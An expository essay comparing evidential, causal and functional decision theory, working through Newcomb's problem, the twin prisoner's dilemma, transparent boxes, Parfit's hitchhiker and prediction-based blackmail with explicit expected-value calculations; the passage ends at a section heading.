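# Why evidential decision theory gets Newcomb's problem right by accident, and the variants that defeat it

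## Evidential expected value, causation and logical dependence

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent choosing under uncertainty should take the act with the highest expected utility conditional on its taking that act. Roughly, the agent should do whatever it would be gladdest to learn it was about to do. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey set out the theory in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). Under its main rival, causal decision theory (CDT), the agent evaluates an act only by what it causes, ignoring what it merely indicates. Under functional decision theory (FDT), a more recent proposal, the agent evaluates the possible outputs of its own decision procedure.

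The three rules agree about most ordinary choices but disagree about cases like Newcomb's problem. In that problem, a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it expected the agent to take that box and leave a visible thousand dollars behind. An agent who follows EDT leaves the thousand and gets the million. Some critics think this is the right choice made for the wrong reason. They say that the prediction depends on how the agent makes decisions, but that EDT uses only the resulting correlation, and would give the same weight to a correlation that didn't come from such a dependence. Judging this criticism requires exact statements of the theories and a way to distinguish logical dependence from both correlation and causation.

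### Expected utility and the value of news

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* begins with a flawed argument against studying for an exam. A student reasons that studying is wasted effort if she is going to pass and also if she is going to fail, so she should not study. Her mistake is to treat her chance of passing as fixed, when studying raises it.

The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* assigns utilities and probabilities to the case. The utilities measure how much the agent wants each outcome, and the probabilities are her degrees of belief.

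| | She passes | She fails |
|---|---|---|
| She studies | utility 1, probability 0.9 | utility −8, probability 0.1 |
| She does not study | utility 5, probability 0.2 | utility −2, probability 0.8 |

The probabilities here are conditional. The probability of a state S conditional on an act A is

P(S | A) = P(S and A) / P(A),

which is the share of the probability she gives to A that also falls on S. The definition needs P(A) to be above zero, so EDT has no value to offer for an act that the agent is certain not to perform. An act's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Studying comes to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying to 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6. She should study.

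EDT applies that calculation to every choice. If V is the utility of whatever happens, the rule is to pick the act A with the highest E(V | A), the expectation of V conditional on A. In *Decision*, a later restatement of his theory, Jeffrey calls this quantity the "desirability" of A. It is defined for any proposition, whether or not anyone can make it true. For example, a person can prefer a sunny day tomorrow to a rainy one while knowing that they can't control the weather. Desirability is also commonly called "news value", because the desirability of sunshine is how welcome the news of sunshine would be. An EDT agent ranks its own acts on the same scale.

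This approach is attractive partly because it uses conditional probability, which is well understood, and doesn't have to explain causation, which is disputed. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* also shows that the calculation gives the same result however the agent divides up the possible states, so the agent cannot go wrong by dividing them badly. In the student's table, for example, "pass" and "fail" are not independent of what she does, and the conditional probabilities correct for that.

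Conditional probabilities measure evidence, and one event can be evidence for another without causing it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if a coin of unknown bias lands heads, you have more reason to expect heads on the next toss, though the first toss doesn't affect the second. Under EDT, an act gets credit for a good outcome it is evidence for, whether or not it causes that outcome. In *Causal decision theory*, Lewis (1988, first published in 1981) called this "an irrational policy of managing the news", meaning that the agent chooses an act because it indicates a good state of the world that it does nothing to bring about.

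### What the act can influence

Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, write EDT and CDT in a common form that isolates the disagreement. Divide everything the agent cares about or is unsure of into two parts. C stands for the factors that the act can causally influence. K stands for all the others: the past, tomorrow's weather, the way a coin has already landed. Let U(A, K) be the expected utility of doing A when the K-factors are a certain way, averaged over whatever A might then cause:

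U(A, K) = Σ P(C | K and A) × u(A, K, C), summing over C.

Both theories use this quantity. They differ in how they average it over K:

EDT: value of A = Σ P(K | A) × U(A, K)

CDT: value of A = Σ P(K) × U(A, K)

An EDT agent considering act A weights the background facts by their probability given that it does A, while a CDT agent uses their unconditional probability, which is the same for every act. The idea goes back to a 1972 letter from Robert Stalnaker to Lewis. Stalnaker (1980) argued that an agent in Newcomb's problem who wishes it had chosen otherwise has nothing to regret, "since you could have changed only the fair betting odds, not the facts".

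Jeffrey himself came to see the force of this. His favorite causal theory was the one Brian Skyrms published in 1980, which has the same form as the CDT formula above. But he doubted that Newcomb's problem was a genuine decision problem, because the usual description gives enough conditional probabilities to determine how likely each act is before the agent has deliberated. He still thought the old measure was adequate for genuine decisions.

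Causal decision theorists have several ways of making "what the act can influence" precise. The one most useful here comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *The Effects of Interventions*, introduce it with ice cream. Ice cream sales and violent crime rise and fall together, because hot weather increases both. As a graph, with arrows running from cause to effect:

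ice cream sales ← temperature → crime

Suppose half of all days are hot. Sales are high on 80% of hot days and 20% of cold ones, and a violent crime occurs on 30% of hot days and 10% of cold ones. *Conditioning* on low sales means looking only at the days on which sales happened to be low. Four in five of those are cold, so the chance of a crime is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.14. On days with high sales it is 0.26. *Intervening* means making sales low, say by closing every ice cream shop. Temperature then no longer affects sales, so we delete the arrow into "ice cream sales" and leave the rest of the graph unchanged. Half of the days are still hot, so the chance of a crime is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.20, and it would be the same if we forced sales up.

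Pearl writes the intervention as do(sales = low) to distinguish it from observing that sales are low. Temperature plays the role of K here. Conditioning on sales changes its probability, but intervening on sales does not.

CDT then becomes the rule to maximise E(V | do(A)). Barnett's Oxford thesis, *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, describes the calculation. The agent sets the variable for its act to some value, follows the arrows forward to update everything downstream, and averages over what it does not know about the other causes, using the probabilities it already had.

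### Two calculators

Suppose two calculators of different makes, one in Paris and one in Tokyo, are both used to add 6288 and 1048. Neither affects the other, but anyone who sees 7336 on the Paris display can be nearly sure that the Tokyo display shows 7336 too. Some doubt remains because a calculator can malfunction. If 6288 + 1048 had a different sum, it would be different in both places, not just in Paris.

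The example comes from *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017). Two things are logically dependent when the output of one computation determines them both. The paper calls this relation "subjunctive dependence".

They contrast it with mere coincidence. Suppose the calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink. If the owner in Paris had bought a green one, the one in Tokyo would still be pink. The colours may be correlated in the sense that matters for EDT, because an agent might, for whatever reason, give a higher probability to pink in Tokyo on learning of pink in Paris, even though nothing connects them.

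Ordinary causal dependence is a special case. A scribe in Paris copies whatever the calculator displays. The display causes her note, and the note depends on the sum for the same reason the display does.

Logical dependence is harder to distinguish from a common cause, but two calculators can agree without any shared history. Calculators on Earth do share a good deal of history, including the invention of arithmetic, and this might seem to explain their agreement just as hot weather explains the link between ice cream and crime. Barnett's causal graphs rest on a similar assumption, that if two things correlate and neither causes the other, they must have a common cause. Yudkowsky and Soares reply with two calculators on different sides of the universe, one built by humans and one by aliens who discovered arithmetic on their own, which would still agree about 6288 + 1048.

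When a correlation is due to a common cause, it disappears once you know the cause. For example, if you already know that today is hot, you can't learn anything more about crime from ice cream sales. Philosophers say that the cause "screens off" one from the other. But if someone knows everything about how both calculators were built and which keys were pressed, and hasn't done the sum, the display in Paris is still excellent evidence about the display in Tokyo. They are missing the answer to the sum, and more facts about the calculators' history won't supply it unless they work it out.

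### Setting the output of a procedure

An agent's decision procedure is the function from its beliefs, goals and observations to an act. This function can be computed in more than one place, just as two calculators can work out the same sum. If a predictor has an accurate model of the agent, the prediction and the act both follow from the procedure's output, even though the prediction came first and the act cannot influence it.

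FDT is CDT with the point of intervention moved. Where a CDT agent supposes a change in its physical act, an FDT agent supposes a change in the output of the procedure, and lets the change run to every place where someone or something carries out or models that procedure. The three rules now look like this:

- EDT: choose the act a with the highest E(V | a).
- CDT: choose the act a with the highest E(V | do(a)).
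- FDT: choose the act a with the highest E(V | do(the procedure outputs a)).

EDT and CDT also condition the probabilities on what the agent has observed. FDT instead treats the observation as an input to the agent's decision procedure, so the agent sets the procedure's output *for that observation*. This difference doesn't matter in the student's case, but it matters a lot in some later cases.

In Isaacs and Levinstein's notation, FDT uses the same formula as CDT but with a different K. An accurate prediction belongs to K for a CDT agent, because the act does not influence it, but not for an FDT agent, because the decision procedure does. Both theories weight K by P(K), not P(K | A). Isaacs and Levinstein conclude that one cannot accuse FDT of managing the news, even where it recommends the same act as EDT. One can still accuse it of, for example, relying on the wrong counterfactuals. A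 function that returns 7336 does so in every possible world, so an FDT agent considering a different output has to reason about what would follow from something impossible. The agent also needs a graph of logical dependences, and Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody yet knows how to construct one in general.

The theories therefore disagree about which of an act's correlations to keep when the agent imagines acting differently:

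| What links the act to some other fact | EDT | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The act causes it | keeps | keeps | keeps |
| One computation settles both | keeps | drops | keeps |
| A common cause, with no shared computation | keeps | drops | drops |
| Coincidence | keeps | drops | drops |

### When the rules agree, and when they stop

Most decisions involve only the top row of that table, and Lewis allowed that a theory without causes "will do when the causal relations are right for it". The student's choice shows how. Assume that studying is the whole reason why her chance of passing is 0.9 in one case and 0.2 in the other. One way to fill in the story is that 20% of students like her would pass regardless, 70% would pass only if they studied, and 10% would fail regardless. She cannot tell which kind she is, and her decision gives her no clue. Her kind is then the K-factor, and it has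 the same probability whatever she does:

- Studying: 0.2 × 1 + 0.7 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1
- Not studying: 0.2 × 5 + 0.7 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−2) = −0.6

These CDT values match the EDT values. In Pearl's terms, no arrow in the graph runs from a cause of passing into the decision to study, so intervening on the decision removes no misleading correlation and gives the same probabilities as conditioning on it. FDT also yields 0.1 and −0.6. Nobody is predicting the student or running a copy of her reasoning, so changing her procedure's output would change only her act and its effects.

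A variant of the problem keeps every number in the first table but changes the reason for them. Studying has no effect on this exam, which tests raw talent. Talented students mostly pass, and they also tend to study. The student does not know whether she is talented. If she thinks she is equally likely to study or not, her overall chance of passing is 0.55, and under CDT it stays at 0.55 whichever act she considers. Studying is then worth 0.55 × 1 + 0.45 × (−8) = −3.05, and not studying is worth 0.55 × 5 + 0.45 × (−2) = 1.85. The argument that studying is wasted effort is now sound, though it was mistaken in the original problem. FDT agrees with CDT, because her talent is not a computation of what she will decide. EDT still recommends studying, which it values at 0.1 against −0.6 for not studying, because the probabilities conditional on each act have not changed.

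## Newcomb's problem: one-boxing because of a correlation

Under EDT, the student facing a test of raw talent studies anyway, because studying is evidence of talent even though it doesn't create it. Newcomb's problem has a similar structure, but many people think the evidence should count in this case. The philosopher Robert Nozick published the problem in 1969 and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb.

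An agent stands in front of two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque. A predictor put $1,000,000 in box B if she expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected the agent to take both. So far, 99% of her predictions have been correct. Nothing the agent does now can change what is in box B. Philosophers call taking only box B "one-boxing" and taking both boxes "two-boxing".

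### How accurate the predictor has to be

Count each dollar as one unit of utility, and suppose that the predictor is equally good at recognising one-boxers and two-boxers. The conditional probabilities are then:

| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000, probability 0.99 | $0, probability 0.01 |
| Agent takes both | $1,001,000, probability 0.01 | $1,000, probability 0.99 |

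EDT gives these values:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So an EDT agent takes one box. Price (2011) gets the same figures in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*. Yudkowsky and Soares mistakenly print the first figure as $999,000 at one point.

The predictor could be much worse than this. If her accuracy is r, EDT recommends one-boxing when

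r × 1,000,000 > (1 − r) × 1,001,000 + r × 1,000.

The right-hand side simplifies to 1,001,000 − 1,000,000r, so the condition is 2,000,000r > 1,001,000, or r > 0.5005. An EDT agent would leave the $1,000 behind whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

Accuracy matters here only because of the correlation it produces. Suppose that 99% of people take both boxes and that a lazy predictor always predicts two-boxing. She is right 99% of the time, but box B is always empty, and an EDT agent who knows how she works takes both boxes. The general formula doesn't assume equal accuracy:

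value of one box − value of both = $1,000,000 × [P(full | one box) − P(full | both)] − $1,000

The quantity in square brackets is the correlation between the act and the contents of box B. EDT recommends one-boxing whenever this correlation is greater than 0.001, and with the original predictor it is 0.98.

### Dominance

A CDT agent also has some probability p that box B is full, but uses the same p for both acts, because neither act affects the contents:

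- One box: p × $1,000,000
- Both boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, so the agent can decide without knowing p. A CDT agent that follows this argument can work out that the predictor probably followed it too. It therefore expects box B to be empty, sets p at about 0.01, and takes both boxes because their expected value is $11,000, compared with $10,000 for box B alone.

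This is an argument from dominance. One act dominates another if it does at least as well in every possible state and better in at least one. The student who argued against studying also used dominance, but her argument failed because studying made her more likely to pass. Dominance reasoning is safe only when the states are independent of the acts. Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* traces the whole dispute between the two theories to the kind of independence required. EDT requires probabilistic independence, while CDT requires causal independence. The contents of box B are causally but not probabilistically independent of the choice, so the argument works under CDT and fails under EDT.

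Yudkowsky and Soares reject the dominance argument for another reason. The argument requires us to hold the prediction fixed while we imagine a different act. If the prediction came from an accurate model of the agent, they think this is like imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum remains 7336. They don't regard dominance as a neutral test between decision theories, because each theory has its own way of imagining a different act and so its own version of dominance.

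### FDT's route to the same numbers

FDT also values one-boxing at $990,000 and two-boxing at $11,000. To evaluate one-boxing, an FDT agent supposes that its decision procedure outputs "one box". That output determines the act. It also determines the prediction 99% of the time, because the predictor worked out in advance what the procedure would do, perhaps with a computer simulation or just notes on paper. To evaluate two-boxing, the agent supposes that the procedure outputs "both boxes", which makes the probability of a full box 0.01.

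One objection is that an FDT agent who understands all this will be nearly certain that it is going to one-box, and so 99% sure that box B is full, so it may as well take the extra $1,000 too. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the agent still has to consider what would be true if it took both boxes. Its procedure would have to output "both boxes", and then the predictor would probably have expected that and left box B empty. The agent can reason this way without believing that its choice sends a signal into the past.

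### Playing against a twin

The same disagreement arises without any boxes. In the prisoner's dilemma, two people choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a version in which the agent plays against a psychological twin, who reasons in the same way:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
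|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

These are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, with the twin's cooperation in place of the full box. David Lewis showed in 1979 that the two problems have the same structure. If the twin makes the same choice as the agent 99% of the time, the expected value under EDT is $990,000 for cooperating and $11,000 for defecting, so an EDT agent cooperates. A CDT agent defects for the extra $1,000, its twin does the same, and they get $1,000 each. An FDT agent treats the two choices as outputs of a single procedure and cooperates.

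How closely the players must match for EDT to recommend cooperating depends on the payoffs. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) uses smaller ones: 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and, if only one player defects, 3 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator. If the players match with probability r, EDT values cooperating at 2r and defecting at r + 3(1 − r) = 3 − 2r, so it recommends cooperating when r is above 0.75. Soares and Fallenstein think cooperation is prudent at 90%, where EDT values cooperating at 1.8 and defecting at 1.2. A CDT agent who thinks the other player will cooperate with probability p values cooperating at 2p and defecting at 2p + 1, so it defects.

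Soares and Fallenstein allow that CDT is right to recommend defection when someone can rewrite one copy of a program after the copying without changing the other. But someone writing the program that both copies will run should make it cooperate.

The twins must also respond to the same inputs. In Soares's blog post *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory*, a person and a clone sit in a red room and a green room and can trade tokens of those colours. Soares admits that the rooms make the game slightly asymmetric, because a procedure could give one answer for red and another for green. He suggests replacing the players with two copies of a deterministic program that can't distinguish the colours.

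### The charge of accident

In a different argument, Yudkowsky and Soares invent a rule under which an agent takes whichever act comes first in the alphabet. "One box" comes before "two boxes", so the agent will one-box. A competent predictor will foresee this, and the agent will usually get the million. If one-boxing is the right choice, this agent makes it by accident, since the rule has nothing to do with money or predictors.

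EDT is much better than the alphabetical rule. An EDT agent one-boxes because a full box is more likely given that it one-boxes, which is true because the predictor modelled the agent. Critics object that EDT's calculation includes the first fact but leaves out the second. The general formula above represents the predictor only by two conditional probabilities. If they differ by 0.98, one-boxing comes out $979,000 ahead, whether the difference is due to a model of the agent's reasoning or to a gene that influences both the agent's choice and the person filling the box. An FDT agent would distinguish these cases, taking one box in the first and both in the second, provided that the gene's influence didn't depend on anyone computing the agent's decision.

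Soares and Fallenstein call the unwanted links "spurious correlations". They mean facts about what might actually lead the agent to take an action, which they think are irrelevant to what would happen if the agent took it.

The word "accident" could mislead here. An EDT agent isn't lucky to win the million. It will win it nearly every time if the predictor is good and the agent knows this. The charge concerns the reason for its choice. EDT follows correlation, the critics think the agent should follow logical dependence, and in Newcomb's problem the two happen to coincide. If that is correct, EDT ought to go wrong wherever they come apart, in either direction:

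| | A fact that depends logically on the agent's decision | A fact that does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Correlated with the act** | Newcomb's problem and the twin: EDT and FDT agree | EDT should give something up for good news that the act does nothing to bring about |
| **Not correlated with the act** | EDT should ignore a dependence that matters | The fact makes no difference to either theory's choice |

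The smoking lesion, in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, belongs in the top right cell. The bottom left cell holds a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can see that box B is full before choosing. An accurate prediction of an act ought to correlate with it, but because this agent already knows what is in the box, taking both boxes tells it nothing more about the contents, even though the predictor decided what to put there by modelling this choice.

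Supporters of CDT and FDT agree that an agent shouldn't give anything up because of a correlation if the outcome doesn't depend causally or logically on its choice, so both groups would count a failure in the top right cell against EDT. The other half of the test is more disputed. When the agent can see the million, CDT and EDT both recommend taking both boxes, and Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that most people who have considered the case agree. Only someone who already thinks that logical dependence should guide the choice will call that recommendation a failure.

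### Does it matter how a theory gets its answer?

The charge assumes that a theory can recommend the right act and still be at fault. Vassend defends this assumption in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing* (*Ergo*, 2022). Vassend holds that a complete theory of rational action should reach its verdicts "in the right way", and uses an example without a predictor to argue that EDT doesn't.

A computer works well but freezes about once every three weeks. Its owner knows nothing about repairs, and there is no repair shop nearby. She should leave it alone. The natural reasoning is that leaving it alone won't change how it behaves, while tampering with it will probably make it worse. In terms of conditional probability, the two premises seem to be:

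- P(works | left alone) = P(works)
- P(works | tampered with) < P(works)

These conflict because P(works) is the average of the two conditional probabilities, weighted by how likely she is to do each thing, so if one is below the average, the other must be above it. For example, say the computer has a 2/3 chance of getting through the week if she leaves it alone and a 1/3 chance if she tampers, and there is a one in ten chance that she will tamper. Then P(works) = 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1/3, or about 0.63. Leaving the computer alone raises the probability to about 0.67, so under EDT doing nothing counts as good news about the computer.

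CDT avoids the conflict by using more than one set of probabilities. One set describes the computer considered apart from the owner's choices, and each intervention produces another. Doing nothing leaves the first set unchanged, so both premises can be true.

EDT still recommends leaving the computer alone, since 2/3 is more than 1/3. Vassend replies that the owner may not have any such numbers and may have to infer what to do from the two premises alone. An evidentialist could give up the first premise and accept that leaving the computer alone makes it more likely to work. Vassend objects that the owner could then no longer set P(works) from the computer's past record without first estimating how likely she is to tamper.

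Little seems to be lost. The record comes from weeks in which nobody tampered, so the owner can use it for P(works | left alone), the probability EDT needs. The proof also requires some chance of tampering. If the owner is certain to leave the computer alone, P(works) equals P(works | left alone) and both premises can hold, at least for someone who, like Vassend, accepts probabilities conditional on an act with zero probability.

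Vassend has a better answer to evidentialists who say that EDT is only a rule for using conditional probabilities and that agents may arrive at them however they like. An evidentialist with that freedom could set P(cancer | smoking) equal to P(cancer | do(smoking)) and copy CDT's advice in every case. Evidentialists who want a distinct theory therefore have to explain which grounds for a conditional probability are legitimate. The charge that EDT gets Newcomb's problem right by accident is partly a complaint about those grounds. Vassend's own conclusion, however, favours CDT and doesn't support one-boxing.

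### Rejecting the charge

Many causal decision theorists would deny that EDT gets Newcomb's problem right. In the blog post *Why would you do that?*, Schwarz calls two-boxing "clearly the right answer". On this view, EDT makes the same mistake in Newcomb's problem as when it tells the student to study for a test of talent.

Lewis described the disagreement as one between two kinds of conditional. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* illustrates the difference with Kennedy's assassination. "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, somebody else did" is plainly true, because somebody shot him. "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, somebody else would have" is a much bolder claim. One-boxers rely on the first kind of conditional (if I take one box, I will be a millionaire), and two-boxers on the second (if I took only one box, I would be $1,000 poorer than if I took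 both). The wealth of one-boxers didn't sway Lewis, who called them "richly pre-rewarded" because the predictor had settled their good fortune before they chose. But he considered the debate "hopelessly deadlocked" and didn't expect to convince them.

The philosopher James Joyce has argued that the predictor rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that someone can devise a problem to reward any bad rule, even the alphabetical rule, by paying only the agents who follow it. But Newcomb's predictor pays according to the act she expects, however the agent arrives at it, so a CDT agent would get the million too if it predictably took one box. This answers the complaint that the problem is rigged against a particular theory. It doesn't answer Lewis, who agreed that one-boxers get richer but denied that this made their choice rational.

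Evidentialists reject the charge. They accept that one-boxing is right and think the correlation is reason enough to do it. Horwich (1985), in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem*, argues that familiar decisions can't settle the choice between EDT and CDT, because the two theories agree about them. He prefers EDT partly because it is simpler.

In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Ahmed attacks CDT with an example in which Suzie must choose between two bets on P, the proposition that the past state of the world was such as to cause her to take Bet 2. Bet 1 wins $10 if P is true and loses $1 if it is false. Bet 2 wins $1 if P is true and loses $10 if it is false. CDT recommends Bet 1, because it pays $9 more whether or not P is true, and Suzie can't affect the past. But if she takes Bet 1, P is false and she is certain to lose $1, whereas if she takes Bet 2, she is certain to win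 $1. EDT recommends Bet 2 because her choice is perfectly correlated with P, and Ahmed thinks this is reason enough to take it. A supporter of FDT could agree that she should take Bet 2 but dispute the explanation, since P is true only if Suzie's own decision procedure outputs "Bet 2".

Price defends one-boxing by questioning the contrast between evidence and causation. In one of his examples, an agent must bet on a fair coin, winning $100 for a correct bet on heads or $50 for a correct bet on tails. An infallible source adds that when this agent bets, the coin lands tails about 99% of the time. Going by the known chances, a bet on heads is worth $50 and a bet on tails $25. Going by the source, heads is worth $1 and tails $49.50. Lewis held in his work on chance that such information should override the known chances, so the agent should bet on tails. Price then adds the option of not betting.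 The source's information is now conditional on the agent's betting, and Lewis's version of CDT excludes probabilities conditional on acts, so the probability of tails returns to 0.5 and CDT recommends heads. Price finds it implausible that adding an option nobody would want should reverse the choice.

A CDT agent can avoid this problem if it can predict its own behaviour. If it gives probability q to betting, its overall probability for tails is 0.5 + 0.49q, and CDT recommends betting on tails once q is above about 0.34. Since betting is free, q should be close to 1. Price could object that, in his view, agents don't have probabilities for their own acts while they are deliberating.

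Price's remedy is to let an agent's beliefs about causation follow its conditional probabilities, provided the agent assesses them as someone deciding what to do. If a full box is still more likely given one-boxing from that point of view, Price thinks the agent should one-box and can even count its choice as a cause of the full box. EDT's calculation would then leave nothing out, because there would be no causal fact separate from the correlation. Price also wants to agree with CDT in realistic medical versions of the problem, where a common cause explains the correlation. He therefore has to show that the correlation disappears for a deliberating agent in the medical cases but survives in Newcomb's problem.

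## Transparent boxes and Parfit's hitchhiker: when an observation removes the correlation

Price needs the correlation in Newcomb's problem to persist while the agent deliberates. Even if it does, it disappears once the agent sees inside box B. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a version of the problem from Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006), in which both boxes are transparent. Box A holds $1,000 as before. The predictor put $1,000,000 in box B if she expected the agent to leave box A behind on seeing both boxes full, and otherwise left box B empty. She is right 99% of the time. The agent walks in, sees the million, and must decide whether to leave the thousand.

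An FDT agent takes only box B, even though it can see that the extra thousand is available, whereas an EDT or CDT agent would take both boxes.

### What looking does to the probabilities

Imagine 200 agents who are about to face this problem. On seeing box B full, half of them would take one box and the other half would take both. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, we can expect these numbers:

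| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Would take one box on seeing it full | 99 | 1 |
| Would take both on seeing it full | 1 | 99 |

Before looking, an agent that doesn't know which half it belongs to has the same conditional probabilities as in the original problem. A full box has probability 0.99 if the agent is a one-boxer and 0.01 if it is a two-boxer, so the correlation is 0.98.

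Now the agent looks and sees the million. This rules out the right-hand column. Of the 100 agents who remain, 99 will take one box and one will take both, and all of them are standing in front of a full box. The probability of a full box is 1 given either act, so the correlation is zero. The general formula for Newcomb's problem then gives:

value of one box − value of both = $1,000,000 × (1 − 1) − $1,000 = −$1,000

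When the agent sees that the box is full, EDT values taking only that box at $1,000,000 and taking both at $1,001,000. If the agent had seen an empty box, the probability that it was full would have been 0 whichever act the agent chose, so taking both would again have been worth $1,000 more.

Seeing the million is still evidence about the agent, since 99 of the 100 agents who see it go on to take one box. But EDT uses only what the act indicates about the box's contents, and the act indicates nothing about them once the agent has seen them.

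The logical dependence is still there. The predictor can work out that an EDT agent would take both boxes on seeing the million, so she nearly always leaves box B empty. With her 1% error rate, the agent averages 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, and a CDT agent averages the same amount.

### FDT's calculation

An FDT agent treats seeing the million as an input to its procedure, so it chooses the output for a full box without revising the probability that the box is full. It evaluates each possible output for both an accurate and a mistaken prediction. Let q be the chance that the agent would take both boxes if it saw box B empty.

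If the output for a full box is "one box":

- With probability 0.99 the predictor is right and fills the box, and the agent gets $1,000,000.
- With probability 0.01 she is wrong and leaves it empty. The agent then acts on its output for an empty box and gets $1,000 with probability q.
- The total is 990,000 + 10q.

If the output for a full box is "both boxes":

- With probability 0.99 she is right and leaves the box empty, and the agent gets $1,000 with probability q.
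- With probability 0.01 she is wrong and fills it, and the agent gets $1,001,000.
- The total is 10,010 + 990q.

Whatever q is, one-boxing averages at least $979,010 more than two-boxing. The predictor's rule concerns only what the agent does on seeing a full box, so the agent loses nothing by taking the thousand when box B is empty, and q should be 1. An FDT agent therefore averages $990,010. With q at 1, it would one-box for any predictor that is right more than about 50.03% of the time.

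Oddly, an agent looking at a million dollars evaluates taking both boxes mostly by imagining that the million isn't there. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this. They think an agent should allow for the possibility that it would have seen something different if its act were different.

FDT differs from EDT here in two ways, and it needs both to get the million. It lets the prediction vary with the procedure's output, and it doesn't hold the observed contents of the box fixed. Suppose an agent knew that the prediction depended on its procedure's output but still treated box B as full in every case it considered. It would compare $1,000,000 with $1,001,000 and take both boxes, just like an EDT agent.

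### A ride out of the desert

The philosopher Derek Parfit described a case with the same structure. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers it a ride to the city if it will withdraw $1,000 on arrival and pay her. She can't enforce the agreement, but she can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Dying would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000.

Once the agent is in the city, paying costs $1,000 and gains it nothing. EDT values paying at −$1,000 and not paying at $0, because both values are conditional on having arrived, and CDT agrees. An agent who can foresee this can't honestly promise to pay, so the driver usually leaves it behind. On average:

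- An agent who would pay gets 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990.
- An agent who wouldn't pay gets 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000.

The gap is $979,010, the same as between FDT and EDT agents in the transparent-box problem. Subtracting $1,001,000 from every payoff in that problem gives the hitchhiker's payoffs: −$1,000 for leaving the thousand beside a full box, $0 for taking both full boxes, and −$1,000,000 for taking the thousand beside an empty box.

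Many people would pay the driver but take both transparent boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares think we can't trust this pair of judgements, because the two problems differ only in presentation. The money is vivid in the transparent-box problem, whereas death is vivid in the hitchhiker problem, where refusing to pay also means betraying the person who saved your life.

Two-boxers can appeal to this last difference. They can say that we are willing to pay the driver out of gratitude and respect for promises, which the problem excludes by supposing that the agent cares only about its own payoff. To test this, we could replace the driver with a machine that demands that the agent burn $1,000. Anyone who would still burn it once safely in the city has a reason that doesn't depend on morality, and should probably leave the $1,000 behind in the transparent-box case too.

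Both EDT and CDT agents would bind themselves to pay while still in the desert if they could. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind yourself to an act, it is rational to do the act without being bound, since binding takes foresight and may cost money. Some causal decision theorists, including Simon Burgess and James Joyce, reject this and accept that what is rational for an agent can change over time even if its goals don't.

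### Blackmail that depends on a prediction

In mechanical blackmail, the blackmailer has a secret that incriminates both herself and the agent. She has written a program that will publish it, costing each of them $1,000,000, unless the agent wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. She can't stop the program once it is running, so she runs it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. The agent has just received a letter announcing that the program is running.

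Given the letter, EDT values paying at −$1,000 and refusing at −$1,000,000, so an EDT agent pays. A CDT agent also pays. The blackmailer sent the letter because she knew the agent would pay. An FDT agent considers what its decision procedure outputs when a letter arrives. If the output is "pay", the blackmailer runs the program and the agent loses $1,000. If it is "refuse", the blackmailer, as a perfect predictor, never runs the program and the agent loses nothing, so the FDT agent refuses.

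Now suppose she always blackmails agents who would pay and, with probability e, mistakenly blackmails an agent who would refuse. Refusing then costs e × $1,000,000 on average, compared with $1,000 for paying, so FDT recommends refusing only if e is below 0.1%. At 0.09%, refusing costs $900 on average, and the agent refuses even when holding the letter and knowing she has made a mistake. At 0.11%, refusing costs $1,100 on average, and the agent pays. Yudkowsky and Soares misprint 0.11% as 0.011%, at which refusing would cost only $110.

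FDT requires a much better predictor here than in the transparent Newcomb problem, because a payer never loses the million. In general, refusing is worthwhile when e is less than the demand divided by the damage. The demand and the damage are much closer in Soares and Fallenstein's counterfactual blackmail problem, where the victim is an artificial agent that trades on the stock market. A researcher who has the agent's source code can release a virus that will cost her and the agent at least $150 million each unless the agent sends her $100 million. Soares and Fallenstein assume that she predicts perfectly, but by the same formula refusing would be worthwhile even if she mistakenly targeted nearly two-thirds of the agents who would refuse.

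These cases don't count against EDT in particular, since CDT agents pay too. In another case, XOR blackmail, only the EDT agent pays.

### Choosing a policy before looking

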